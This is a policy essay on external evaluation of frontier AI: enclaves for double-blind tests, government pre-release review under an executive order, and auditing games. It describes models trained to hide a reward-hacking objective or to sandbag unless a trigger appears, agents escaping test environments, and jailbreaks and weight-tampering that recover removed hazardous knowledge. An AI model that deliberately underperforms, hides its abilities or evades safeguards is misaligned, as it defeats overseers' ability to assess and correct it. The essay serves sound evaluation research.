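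The model underestimates how much AI companies will disclose to evaluators without an enclave. It predicts no disclosure at all, yet companies have let METR read transcripts and interview staff. Evaluators don't profit from stealing a training method the way a rival investor would, and an evaluator that leaked one would not be invited back. Contracts and reputation already provide some of the protection that comes from hardware in the model.

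The rule of deleting everything when either side refuses would also be dangerous in an evaluation, because a developer whose agent expected a bad result could withdraw without anyone finding out. An evaluation enclave would need to release its finding even if the developer objected, or at least record that a review had started and stopped.

Mistakes can also do more damage in a safety evaluation than in an investment deal. Stephenson and colleagues show that the arrangement still works when the agents make large errors, because the budget limits how much an investor can overpay and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. Nothing similar limits the damage when an evaluator wrongly calls a model safe.

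### What credible forgetting is worth

Schlegel and Sun study the same paradox through an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. People who take it remember doing so, and everyone else can see that they took it. Game theorists normally assume that players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did. The pill removes this assumption, which improves the outcomes of several games.

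In one of their examples, two countries are close to war because neither knows how strong the other is. Each could send a general to inspect the other's weapons, and the two countries could then settle the dispute according to who would have won. Neither country would allow this if the visiting general could use the information to plan an attack, but both might if the generals had to take the pill before leaving. An evaluator who reviews two competing developers is in a similar position.

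Forgetting can also benefit the person who forgets. Suppose a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days and knows only that the most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who remembers a purchase on the first day raises the price on the second, because the purchase shows that the customer will pay a lot. The customer anticipates this and is less willing to buy on the first day. In equilibrium, the shopkeeper charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 otherwise, and earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shopkeeper who forgets charges 0.5 on both days and earns an average of 0.5.

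By the same reasoning, developers might tell more to an evaluator that could forget, because they would risk less by being candid. But an evaluator needs to remember some of what it learns, so that it can check whether a company has fixed the faults found in last year's review and recognise a problem it has already seen at another developer. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance what the evaluator should forget, such as a training recipe, and what it should remember, such as a record of broken promises.

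People can't forget on demand, and a computer could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun therefore rely on enclaves to make a program's forgetting credible.

### Why evaluators keep their tests secret

Evaluators, like developers, have information to protect. If a company sees an evaluator's questions, the questions may end up in its training data by accident, and the next model will score well because it was trained on them. A company could also train a model to behave well only on those questions, or to do badly on questions about dangerous abilities, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out. In national security work, the questions themselves may be hazardous.

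In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) use sets to define the resulting conflict. *M* is the model's owner and *E* is the evaluator.

- I_M and I_E are what each of them knows.
- P_M is the part of I_M that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and P_E is the part of I_E that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner.
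- R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator.

A privacy problem exists if one side needs something that the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual when this is true in both directions, so that neither overlap is empty:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator might need to check whether its test questions appear in the model's training data, which the model's owner won't show. The owner might want to see the questions to judge whether a poor score was fair, or to fix the fault that caused it. Bucknall and colleagues also count assurances as information, such as proof that the tested model is the one customers use.

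An enclave can make R_E smaller without persuading either side to give up a secret, because the evaluator needs a number calculated from the training data instead of the data itself. If that number is enough, R_E may no longer overlap with P_M. But if the evaluator has to read the material to know what to calculate, R_E stays as large as it was and the conflict remains.

Bucknall and colleagues find that work on secure access has mostly protected developers and seldom considered evaluators. The EU Code is an exception because it has a rule against storing or analysing external test inputs without permission, but an evaluator can't easily check that a company follows the rule. An enclave could stop the company from seeing the inputs.

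### How an evaluation runs inside an enclave

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a working procedure that relies on special chips. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign statements about the software it is running. The chip also encrypts its memory with a temporary key, so the machine's owner can't read the data, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

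1. One side starts the enclave, probably on a rented cloud machine. That side can switch it off, but has no other special power.
2. The enclave produces a signed list of hashes, short strings calculated from its software that would change if anyone altered the code. Each side compares them with the hashes of the software it agreed to, and sends nothing if they differ.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
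4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it.

The fifth step is awkward because the code can also contain secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of it. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can't see how the developer arranged the operations, but knows that the hidden code can't copy the test questions to the developer.

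Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The chip's lowest layers of software are closed, and anyone who obtained the secret numbers could forge the signatures. Trask and colleagues describe the guarantee as nearly trustless because the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to break it.

### The glass-box architecture and the limit on extraction

The simplest use of an enclave is to score a model's answers, but a more ambitious design would let evaluators study activations and other internals without obtaining the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this a de facto glass-box evaluation. The design combines an enclave with a standard interface for requesting measurements of the model's internals and a controlled exit that limits how much evaluators can extract. Evaluators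 could look for suppressed abilities, or for hazardous knowledge that the developer tried to remove but only hid. Its three versions divide trust differently between the parties, so that more developers might agree to take part.

A simple way to limit extraction is to cap how much data evaluators can take out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. A cap of 10 megabytes of results over the whole review is a hundred-thousandth of that, far too little to rebuild the model.

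A cap does much less to protect short secrets, such as a training method or the width of a model's hidden layers. An evaluator who could ask a thousand yes-or-no questions about a confidential file might work out 125 characters of its text, one binary digit at a time. A developer worried about its methods therefore has to control the kind of answer as well as the amount, for example by allowing only rounded averages over many documents.

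Each of these limits reduces what evaluators can learn. For example, a detector trained on activations might fail in a way that shows up only in individual cases, and an average would hide that failure. Tight limits work well for questions with a natural numerical answer, such as how often a filter misses dangerous requests, but poorly for investigating one strange transcript.

### What has been tried

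An early trial in 2024 showed that two organisations could share control of an evaluation, but it used only public material, so neither had a secret to protect. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, and the UK institute supplied code and a public set of biology questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), both sides could approve or refuse every computation, and the evaluation took under two hours once the material was in the enclave. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that the test used five rows of the biology dataset.

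In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced two evaluations in which both sides had secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the Gemini model's weights and Google couldn't see the test prompts. AVERI used unreleased prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for sharing private data, supplied the software.

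These pilots did more for the evaluators' privacy than for their access. AVERI staff received the model's responses and judged them, much as they could have through an ordinary connection to the model. The difference was that Google saw neither the prompts nor, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains, the responses. The AVERI evaluation didn't test whether evaluators can use an enclave to answer questions about hidden training data, company logs or a model's internals, the secrets developers are most reluctant to share.

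The protection was also incomplete. Google's engineers found it too difficult to rewrite the model's software using only open components, so AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect all of the code. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google also owned the cloud as well as the model, and its services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running, so the evaluators relied on Google for part of the proof that Google couldn't see their questions.

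The partners published their method but no scores for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, according to MINT. The model was small by 2026 standards and ran on a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. That detail suggests an upper limit on the model's size, and developers usually do not disclose such information.

Work on model internals is at an earlier stage. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has designed an enclave that gives evaluators limited access to a model's activations and gradients and lets them steer the model by changing its activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test of the enclave on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave. The test showed that an existing tool for reading activations works inside an enclave at this scale.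 But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no developer had to decide whether to trust the controls.

The enclave hardware for the glass-box architecture is ready for use, but the interface for examining a model still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar gap across the field between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented.

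### Attacks on the hardware

Encryption doesn't hide everything a chip does. For example, a processor fetches recently used data faster than other data, so another program on the same machine can time its own requests and infer what the enclave has been reading. Attacks that use traces such as timing are called side-channel attacks. Schlegel and Sun list demonstrated attacks that exploit this timing, the order in which programs use memory, and the work a processor does in advance when it guesses what a program will need next. Defences exist for some of these attacks, but they tend to slow the machine down and depend on careful programming.

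Whoever has physical control of the machine has the best opportunity to attack it. The developer's weights are at risk if the evaluator hosts the enclave, and the evaluator's questions are at risk if the developer does. Losing the questions is less serious because the evaluator can write new ones, while the developer can't recall a stolen model. AILuminate already has reserve prompts to replace old ones. It therefore makes sense for the developer to host the enclave for most tests, though evaluators with highly sensitive questions, such as intelligence agencies, may disagree.

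MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, proposes a more cautious system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The system doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. Confidential data stays in a guarded building, and only a disclosure in an agreed format comes out. People check that the equipment is correctly installed. This relies less on Intel, AMD or Nvidia and more on guards and inspectors, so it is probably better suited to rival governments than to a two-week evaluation.

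### The cost for large models

Enclaves used to be far too slow for this work. A prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor, and modern models need graphics chips, which are much faster than either. Newer graphics chips have built-in enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the usual slowdown at 5–7%, but the Pour Demain test on GLM-5.1 took about a third longer than it would have outside an enclave.

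Most of that extra time came from the tool for reading activations. Normally a graphics chip replays a recorded sequence of operations with little instruction from the main processor. The tool interrupts that sequence after each layer to copy out the activations, so the two chips exchange far more messages, and the enclave encrypts every one. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could avoid some of the delay by interrupting only at the layers an evaluator wants to see.

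The penalty may grow as chips improve. Phala, a company that sells this kind of computing, measured a loss of about 10% on one Nvidia chip and 26% on the much faster B300. A faster chip shortens the calculation but not the encryption, so encryption takes up a larger share of the total time. For example, if a job takes 90 seconds of calculation and 10 of encryption, a chip that cuts the calculation to 30 seconds raises encryption's share from 10% to 25%.

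A developer could easily afford even a 38% surcharge on an evaluation that uses $100,000 of computing. Engineering is a more serious obstacle, because the largest models run on many machines and every connection between them needs protection. Trask and colleagues also found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than the computing did. Standard contracts and reusable code would reduce those delays, but a company that changes its software every week will need frequent new reviews.

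### Questions nobody thought to ask

Stephenson and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a buyer may only ask about particular properties. A buyer who wants a forklift asks for proof that the machine can lift 10,000 pounds on a limited amount of fuel. The proof is genuine, but the buyer has bought an elephant, and didn't think to ask how much water it drinks or how it responds to neglect.

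Evaluators often don't know in advance what to look for. If outsiders had written their queries for OpenAI's logs before the Hugging Face investigation, they might have counted attempts to escape the test environment and never searched for the agents' message board. Experts also tend to notice what is odd about a record by reading it.

The enclave in *NDAI* is meant to let the investor's agent see the whole invention, so that it can work out what the invention is and ask sensible questions. In an evaluation, an AI reviewer would go inside the enclave with the company's records, where it could read everything and follow up on anything strange. It would then send out a short finding, and the enclave would erase the rest.

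*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a simple version of this approach, in which a language model runs inside a real enclave and carries out commands on private data. Its code is public. But the two parties agree on the commands in advance, so the model can't follow a lead that neither party foresaw. Giving it more freedom would make it more useful but would also make its output harder to control, because a written finding can leak secrets that a single score can't.

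If the reviewer forgets each review, a company could also remove whatever caused concern and repeat the review until it raised no concerns. The enclave can discourage this by keeping a public count of reviews, but it can't stop a company from practising in private if the reviewer is a model that anyone can download. The evaluator could make practice less useful by giving the reviewer secret instructions, which is another reason to protect evaluators' privacy.

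People outside the enclave would also have trouble noticing the reviewer's mistakes. The Hugging Face investigators could read the transcripts themselves, so they caught errors made by the model that was helping them. If nobody may read the evidence, evaluators could at least test the reviewer beforehand on records with known problems, and have two different models review the same evidence.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested for a related weakness by measuring whether AI agents share information appropriately when they have evidence that they are in an enclave. Ten models were asked to represent an inventor and scored on how much they disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.30 when the prompt told the agents they were not in an enclave and 0.45 when it told them they were. A successful security check raised the average only to 0.47,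 while a failed one cut it to 0.09. The models also differed widely. After a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed much more and GPT-4o much less.

The security checks were simulated, and newer models may do better. The result is a problem for negotiations in which an agent decides what to reveal. It matters less for an evaluation, because the company can load its records directly, so no agent decides what to hold back.

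### Whether the right data went in

An enclave can prove which program ran, but not that the company gave the program the right data. If the company loads a filtered copy of its training set, the enclave will calculate and sign an accurate figure for the wrong data.

The problem is easiest to solve for the model itself. The enclave can hash the weights it tested, and the company can commit to serving customers weights with the same hash. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would expose a switch without revealing anything about the model. Enforcing the commitment requires checking the customers' version as well, perhaps by running it in an enclave too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes having the chips used in training record what they did, so that a developer could prove it ran particular tests at regular intervals.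 This would connect the finished model to its training, but the proposal is for future hardware.

Company records are harder to verify. A developer could publish a hash of each day's logs, which would make later edits detectable. The hash wouldn't reveal activity that the company had never logged, like the agents METR found unmonitored at Anthropic. Evaluators can test for such gaps by planting harmless events in the company's systems and checking from inside the enclave that the logs contain them, but this requires access to the working systems. The enclave could then answer repeated questions about the logs without anyone reading them, as long as a person returns to repeat the check when the systems change.

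## The case for giving government reviewers a fuller and earlier look

Governments hold classified information that bears on how dangerous a model is. For example, a private evaluator might find that a model can explain one difficult step in making a toxin, while an intelligence officer might know that a particular group has already mastered every other step. The officer can't tell the evaluator, so nobody can see how serious the finding is unless someone with a security clearance also tests the model. Supporters of government review conclude that governments should receive more information than private evaluators and receive it earlier.

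Governments can also do more with a warning than private evaluators can. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in the software that controls water pumps. A private evaluator can tell the developer and perhaps publish a report, but officials can find out which utilities run the software and press them to repair it before the model is released. Repairs take time, and after release attackers can use the model to look for the same flaws.

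A government can also take a model off the market, which METR's team at Anthropic can't. The US Commerce Department did this in effect on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a demonstration that users could bypass the models' safeguards. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions four days later.

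The department acted quickly, but only after launch, when customers around the world already depended on the models. If officials had found the weakness earlier, Anthropic could have worked on it without cutting off customers. The senators accepted that the security concern might have been real but warned that even a justified intervention can cause wider harm. A developer could also conclude from the events of June that it should be careful what it tells an agency that can shut down its product.

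### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an order meant to give the government an earlier look. Under the text printed as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the arrangement works like this:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
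2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners receive the model, and the public may wait longer. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) gives its release date as 9 July, 13 days later. If a company gave the government 30 days with the model and its partners the next 13, officials would have it about six weeks before the public.

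Reviewers could also have much less time, because 30 days is a maximum. A draft from May had allowed 90, according to Tom's Hardware. The order creates no licence and no penalty for companies that don't take part. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that companies have cooperated because resisting would be worse for them, which is plausible after what happened to Anthropic in June.

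The case for government review justifies more than the order provides. Only hacking ability triggers review, so the model that explains how to make a toxin wouldn't qualify unless it was also good at hacking. A model that hid its hacking ability on the benchmark would escape review too. The order also covers only access to models and doesn't mention training data, internal test results or safeguards. As written, it could leave an official testing a covered model with less information than a private evaluator at AL1, the lowest of the three access levels.

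The NSA helps to write the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch the agency's errors. The paper proposes sending models first to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and technical staff and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. This seems a good way to get a second opinion without publishing the benchmark, though it would use up some of the 30 days.

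### Models that stay inside the company

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, argues in *Under the Radar* that a government may be late if it gets its first look at a model shortly before release. The institute estimates that in early 2026 the models AI companies used internally were about two months ahead of the public ones. The gap can be longer, as with OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later.

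During those months, a foreign state could steal a model that hacks better than anything American agencies use to defend their networks, and the agencies might not know the model existed. An employee could also misuse it. Some models, like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, never reach the 30-day window because the company doesn't plan to release them.

The institute would require companies to disclose any model that matches or beats their previous best on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. The government could do this under the existing order by interpreting the phrase "under development" broadly, or the president could make access compulsory. The least intrusive option is a regular report, perhaps monthly, on benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to internal models, and known vulnerabilities.

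California already requires something like the third option. Its law SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The office must restrict access to staff who need the summaries, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

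This is a much narrower duty than giving officials a model to test. California receives a summary of the company's conclusions, which can leave out as much as Anthropic's public sentence about the speed of its research did. But the duty applies to models that no customer will ever use, and a developer can meet it without revealing how it trained them. The summary would probably be enough for a government to know when to ask for more.

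### The framework the White House has not published

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework in detail. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as saying that some things being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies met officials in Washington the next day to review the current draft. Fortune (2026) found that much of the rest of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

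Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies for the text and related records under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued them on 1 September. The first release was 132 pages long. The many pages reproduced in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) are almost entirely grey boxes. On 30 October, the government withheld another 30 records in full, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

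One of the 30 is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the Act's national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified material. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, though the government may have classified the document later, or the official may have been describing only part of it.

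Organisations from the left and the right also asked for the framework to be published. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see it while deciding how to regulate frontier AI. The best reply, from The Next Web, is that publishing the framework would show sophisticated adversaries what reviewers check and what they miss.

That is a good reason to hide the test questions, as private evaluators do, but not to hide how long a review can last, which agencies receive the results or how a company can appeal. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption. Officials kept their assessment methods classified but published the key lengths that triggered the rules, so companies knew their obligations. Protect Democracy has asked for the procedures, participants and legal basis, but has said it doesn't want the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

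### Whether Washington should see models before London

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both the American centre and the UK AI Security Institute detailed access to their safeguards. Anthropic supplied several versions of its filters, in set-ups ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also shared documents on the filters' design and the scores the filters gave to the testers' messages. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response.

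OpenAI let the British institute test models with some protections removed and read the reasoning of its safety monitor, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports on weaknesses. The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. Combined with another attack, the flaws could have let an outsider take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Both companies chose what to publish about this work, so the published record may make it look better than it was, but government testers clearly made good use of what they received.

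By autumn 2026, the British institute could no longer count on the same treatment. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, then its latest model, without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models. That same day, Anthropic promised METR wide-ranging access, so it was still open to some outside scrutiny.

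News broke on 25 September that the White House wanted American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By then Anthropic had declined to submit a second model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Pressure from Washington may explain both decisions, though the first became public more than two weeks before the White House's request.

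The White House soon reversed the ban, as Butcher (2026) reported on 11 October in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute would keep its pre-release access, according to Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

The United States has the most direct authority over these companies, and every additional organisation that holds an unreleased model is another target for thieves. These are reasons to let the United States go first, but they support early access for American agencies much better than they support delay for British ones. British hospitals and banks need warning too, and the British institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. If the British institute had to wait for a 30-day American review to end, and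 the public release followed 13 days later, it would have less than half of the EU Code's 20 business days.

The order's wording may even favour such a delay, since a foreign institute could count as one of the "other trusted partners" that receive a model after the US government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says outsiders can't tell whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's access therefore depends on a decision that the White House could reverse again.

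### What a government can do with what it learns

The main objection to giving government reviewers fuller access is that a government has many more lawful uses for a company's secrets after the review than a private evaluator does. A private evaluator usually holds the secrets under a contract and can lawfully do little with them afterward.

**Agencies share information with each other.** The order alone involves the Treasury, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and several White House offices. CAISI, the American testing centre, belongs to the same department as the bureau that issued the June restrictions. Whether or not CAISI had any part in those restrictions, a developer can't assume what it tells a tester will stay with the tester. California's rule that only staff with a specific need may read a report would help, especially if each agency also had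 to record who had seen what.

**Intelligence agencies and the military may want the same findings.** An official who learns that a model can break into a certain kind of router can have the flaw fixed, or keep it secret and use it against another country. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* interprets the order as directing agencies to assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations, although the order doesn't use the word "offensive". A Semafor columnist defends the secrecy partly by arguing that a head start on offensive capabilities could be strategically valuable.

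Some people will see that as a benefit of government review. But the developer may have agreed only to a safety test, and the public is less safe until the router is repaired. The order calls for "use" restrictions on models that companies share but doesn't specify any. A rule could require reviewers to report every software flaw to GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for repairs, unless a separate body approves a delay. Outsiders would have trouble checking compliance, though.

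**Officials can favour some companies over others.** They see several competitors' unreleased models and help to decide who gets early access to them. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations have been approved and notes that nobody has published the criteria. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has played companies off against each other and punished AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. TechRadar mentions Trump's attempt to blacklist Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists proposes published criteria based on what an organisation does, which would make favouritism easier to spot. Keeping reviewers separate from officials who buy AI for the government would also help.

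**Anyone can make a freedom-of-information request to a government agency, but not to a private evaluator.** A developer might therefore fear that a competitor could get its secrets this way. The Protect Democracy case suggests that this risk is small in the United States. Of the 60 pages that the government withheld in October, 46 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. The government argued that the names came from the companies' confidential customer lists. It thus used an exemption meant to protect company secrets to withhold its own decisions about who could have early access. A narrower rule could protect the customer lists but require officials to publish the names of the organisations they approve.

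### American testers and the White House

These uses become more likely when reviewers work closely with political leaders. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former government officials as saying that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

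Critics told the Associated Press that political leaders or the AI industry could get findings altered or muted. Others thought the move could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could happen, because an agency close to the president can get a warning acted on quickly but can also come under pressure to drop one. CAISSI is poorly placed to resist that pressure. It has no permanent director, and because it has stopped publishing its assessments of models, outsiders would struggle to notice if a conclusion changed.

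De Mooy suggests several protections, none of which would require officials to publish their test questions. Reviewers would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a limited delay, and give written reasons. If time ran out, the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Companies could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

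Releasing models by default prevents officials from using delay as an unofficial ban, but it is risky if reviewers are short of staff. CAISSI has $10 million a year, and if its testers couldn't finish in time, the model would go on sale anyway. A short extension for a stated reason would be safer than having officials either approve a model they don't understand or restrict it on weak evidence.

### Earlier access, fuller access or both

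Officials who have to protect hospitals and water companies need warning of what a model can do and when others will have it, which is an argument for earlier access. They can learn most of this from the model itself or from the company's benchmark scores. They don't need the training recipe, and getting it earlier wouldn't help them repair networks.

Government reviewers' classified knowledge is a reason to give them fuller access on certain subjects. To judge whether a real group could misuse a model, cleared staff need the version without refusal training and a good account of the safeguards, as both institutes had in 2025. These staff have no special advantage in judging whether a company's staff read their alerts, or whether a training method makes a model's written reasoning unreliable. Private evaluators can investigate those questions at least as well, and METR has more money for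 them than CAISI does.

Officials' power to restrict a model is another reason to give them fuller information, because poorly informed officials could shut down a safe product or let a dangerous one through. If they propose a restriction, they should be able to ask for the company's relevant test results and safeguard records, and the company should be able to see and answer the evidence for the restriction.

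Together, these arguments favour giving governments the model early, during internal use if its benchmark scores are high enough, and details of the safeguards once the company has built them. Companies would share more sensitive records only when a particular decision depended on them. Executive Order 14409 can't guarantee the accompanying limits on how the government uses this information, because it creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court. A contract could set some of those limits, but a statute would bind every agency that later received the information, and the next president couldn't revoke it by executive order.

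## Whether more information changes what evaluators find

The case for fuller disclosure depends on evaluators reaching different conclusions when they know more. Real reviews rarely show whether this happens, because nobody has a list of the faults the evaluators missed. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model, give auditors different kinds of access, and count how often the auditors find it.

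Most auditing games vary what auditors can do with a model, but hardly any vary how much they know about it. Yet much of the dispute with developers is about access to training records, internal test results and other documents.

### Teams with different access

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its training rewarded it, and to hide this objective. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that auditors with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts and read replies did not.

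The game's result supports fuller access, but only one team worked without it, and that team might have failed even with it. The game also combined access to the training data with access to the weights, which a developer can grant separately. If the auditors found the objective by searching the data, the developer could have withheld the weights, and if they found it in the model's internals, they may not have needed the data.

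In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one team more model access partway through a game. The organisers prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately scored below their real ability on tests, unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The auditors had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try prompts and run detectors on activations, but couldn't train the models. They classified only one model correctly. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging, and the only model they considered safe to deploy was a sandbagger.

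The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full ability, and the auditors' confidence that the model they had trusted was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one honest model they had previously misjudged, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger.

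The team ran out of time before it could fine-tune one of the honest models at all, or train the second sandbagger on the hacking tasks where it was holding back. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that both steps would have helped. The team's extra hours may also explain part of the improvement, since no other team had the same hours without the access.

The rules barred the auditors from identifying the original model behind each version, because they could then have compared the scores. A developer could easily give a real evaluator that comparison. The game didn't measure how much the comparison would help, but the organisers evidently expected it to help a good deal.

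### Tests that alter the model

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared tests that use only prompts with tests that change the model itself. The researchers took 65 versions of a small open model, each trained to remove its hazardous knowledge of biology, and tried to recover that knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six methods that altered the weights or activations.

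The better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It recovered at least as much as a confidential prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them.

Letting evaluators alter a model, rather than only prompt it, could change their conclusion. The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After one kind of training meant to remove that knowledge, it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best method of altering the model brought the score back to 66%.

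If customers can't alter a model, they may never get the 66% version. The result still matters if someone steals the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning. Tests that alter the model can also help predict how it will respond to untried prompts. When Che and colleagues added such tests to prompt tests, the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The share of variation explained therefore rose from about 59% to 69%, which is useful but modest. All of these versions came from one eight-billion-parameter model, so the figures may differ for frontier models.

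### Results with and without safeguards

Evaluators also need to know which version of a model produced a result. Suppose a model gives useful help with 3 of 100 dangerous requests. It may be unable to help with more, or its safeguards may be blocking most of the help it could give. If the version without safeguards helps with 60 of the 100, the safeguards block 95% of the dangerous help, and a customer who gets around them could obtain 20 times as much. If that version also helps with only 3, a customer would gain nothing by getting around the safeguards.

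Evaluators can't tell these cases apart from the figure of 3 in 100 alone. They need results from both versions to decide whether the company should rely on its safeguards or worry about the model's underlying knowledge. They also need the company's own results to be labeled with the version it tested. This label reveals almost nothing about how the company built the model, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it.

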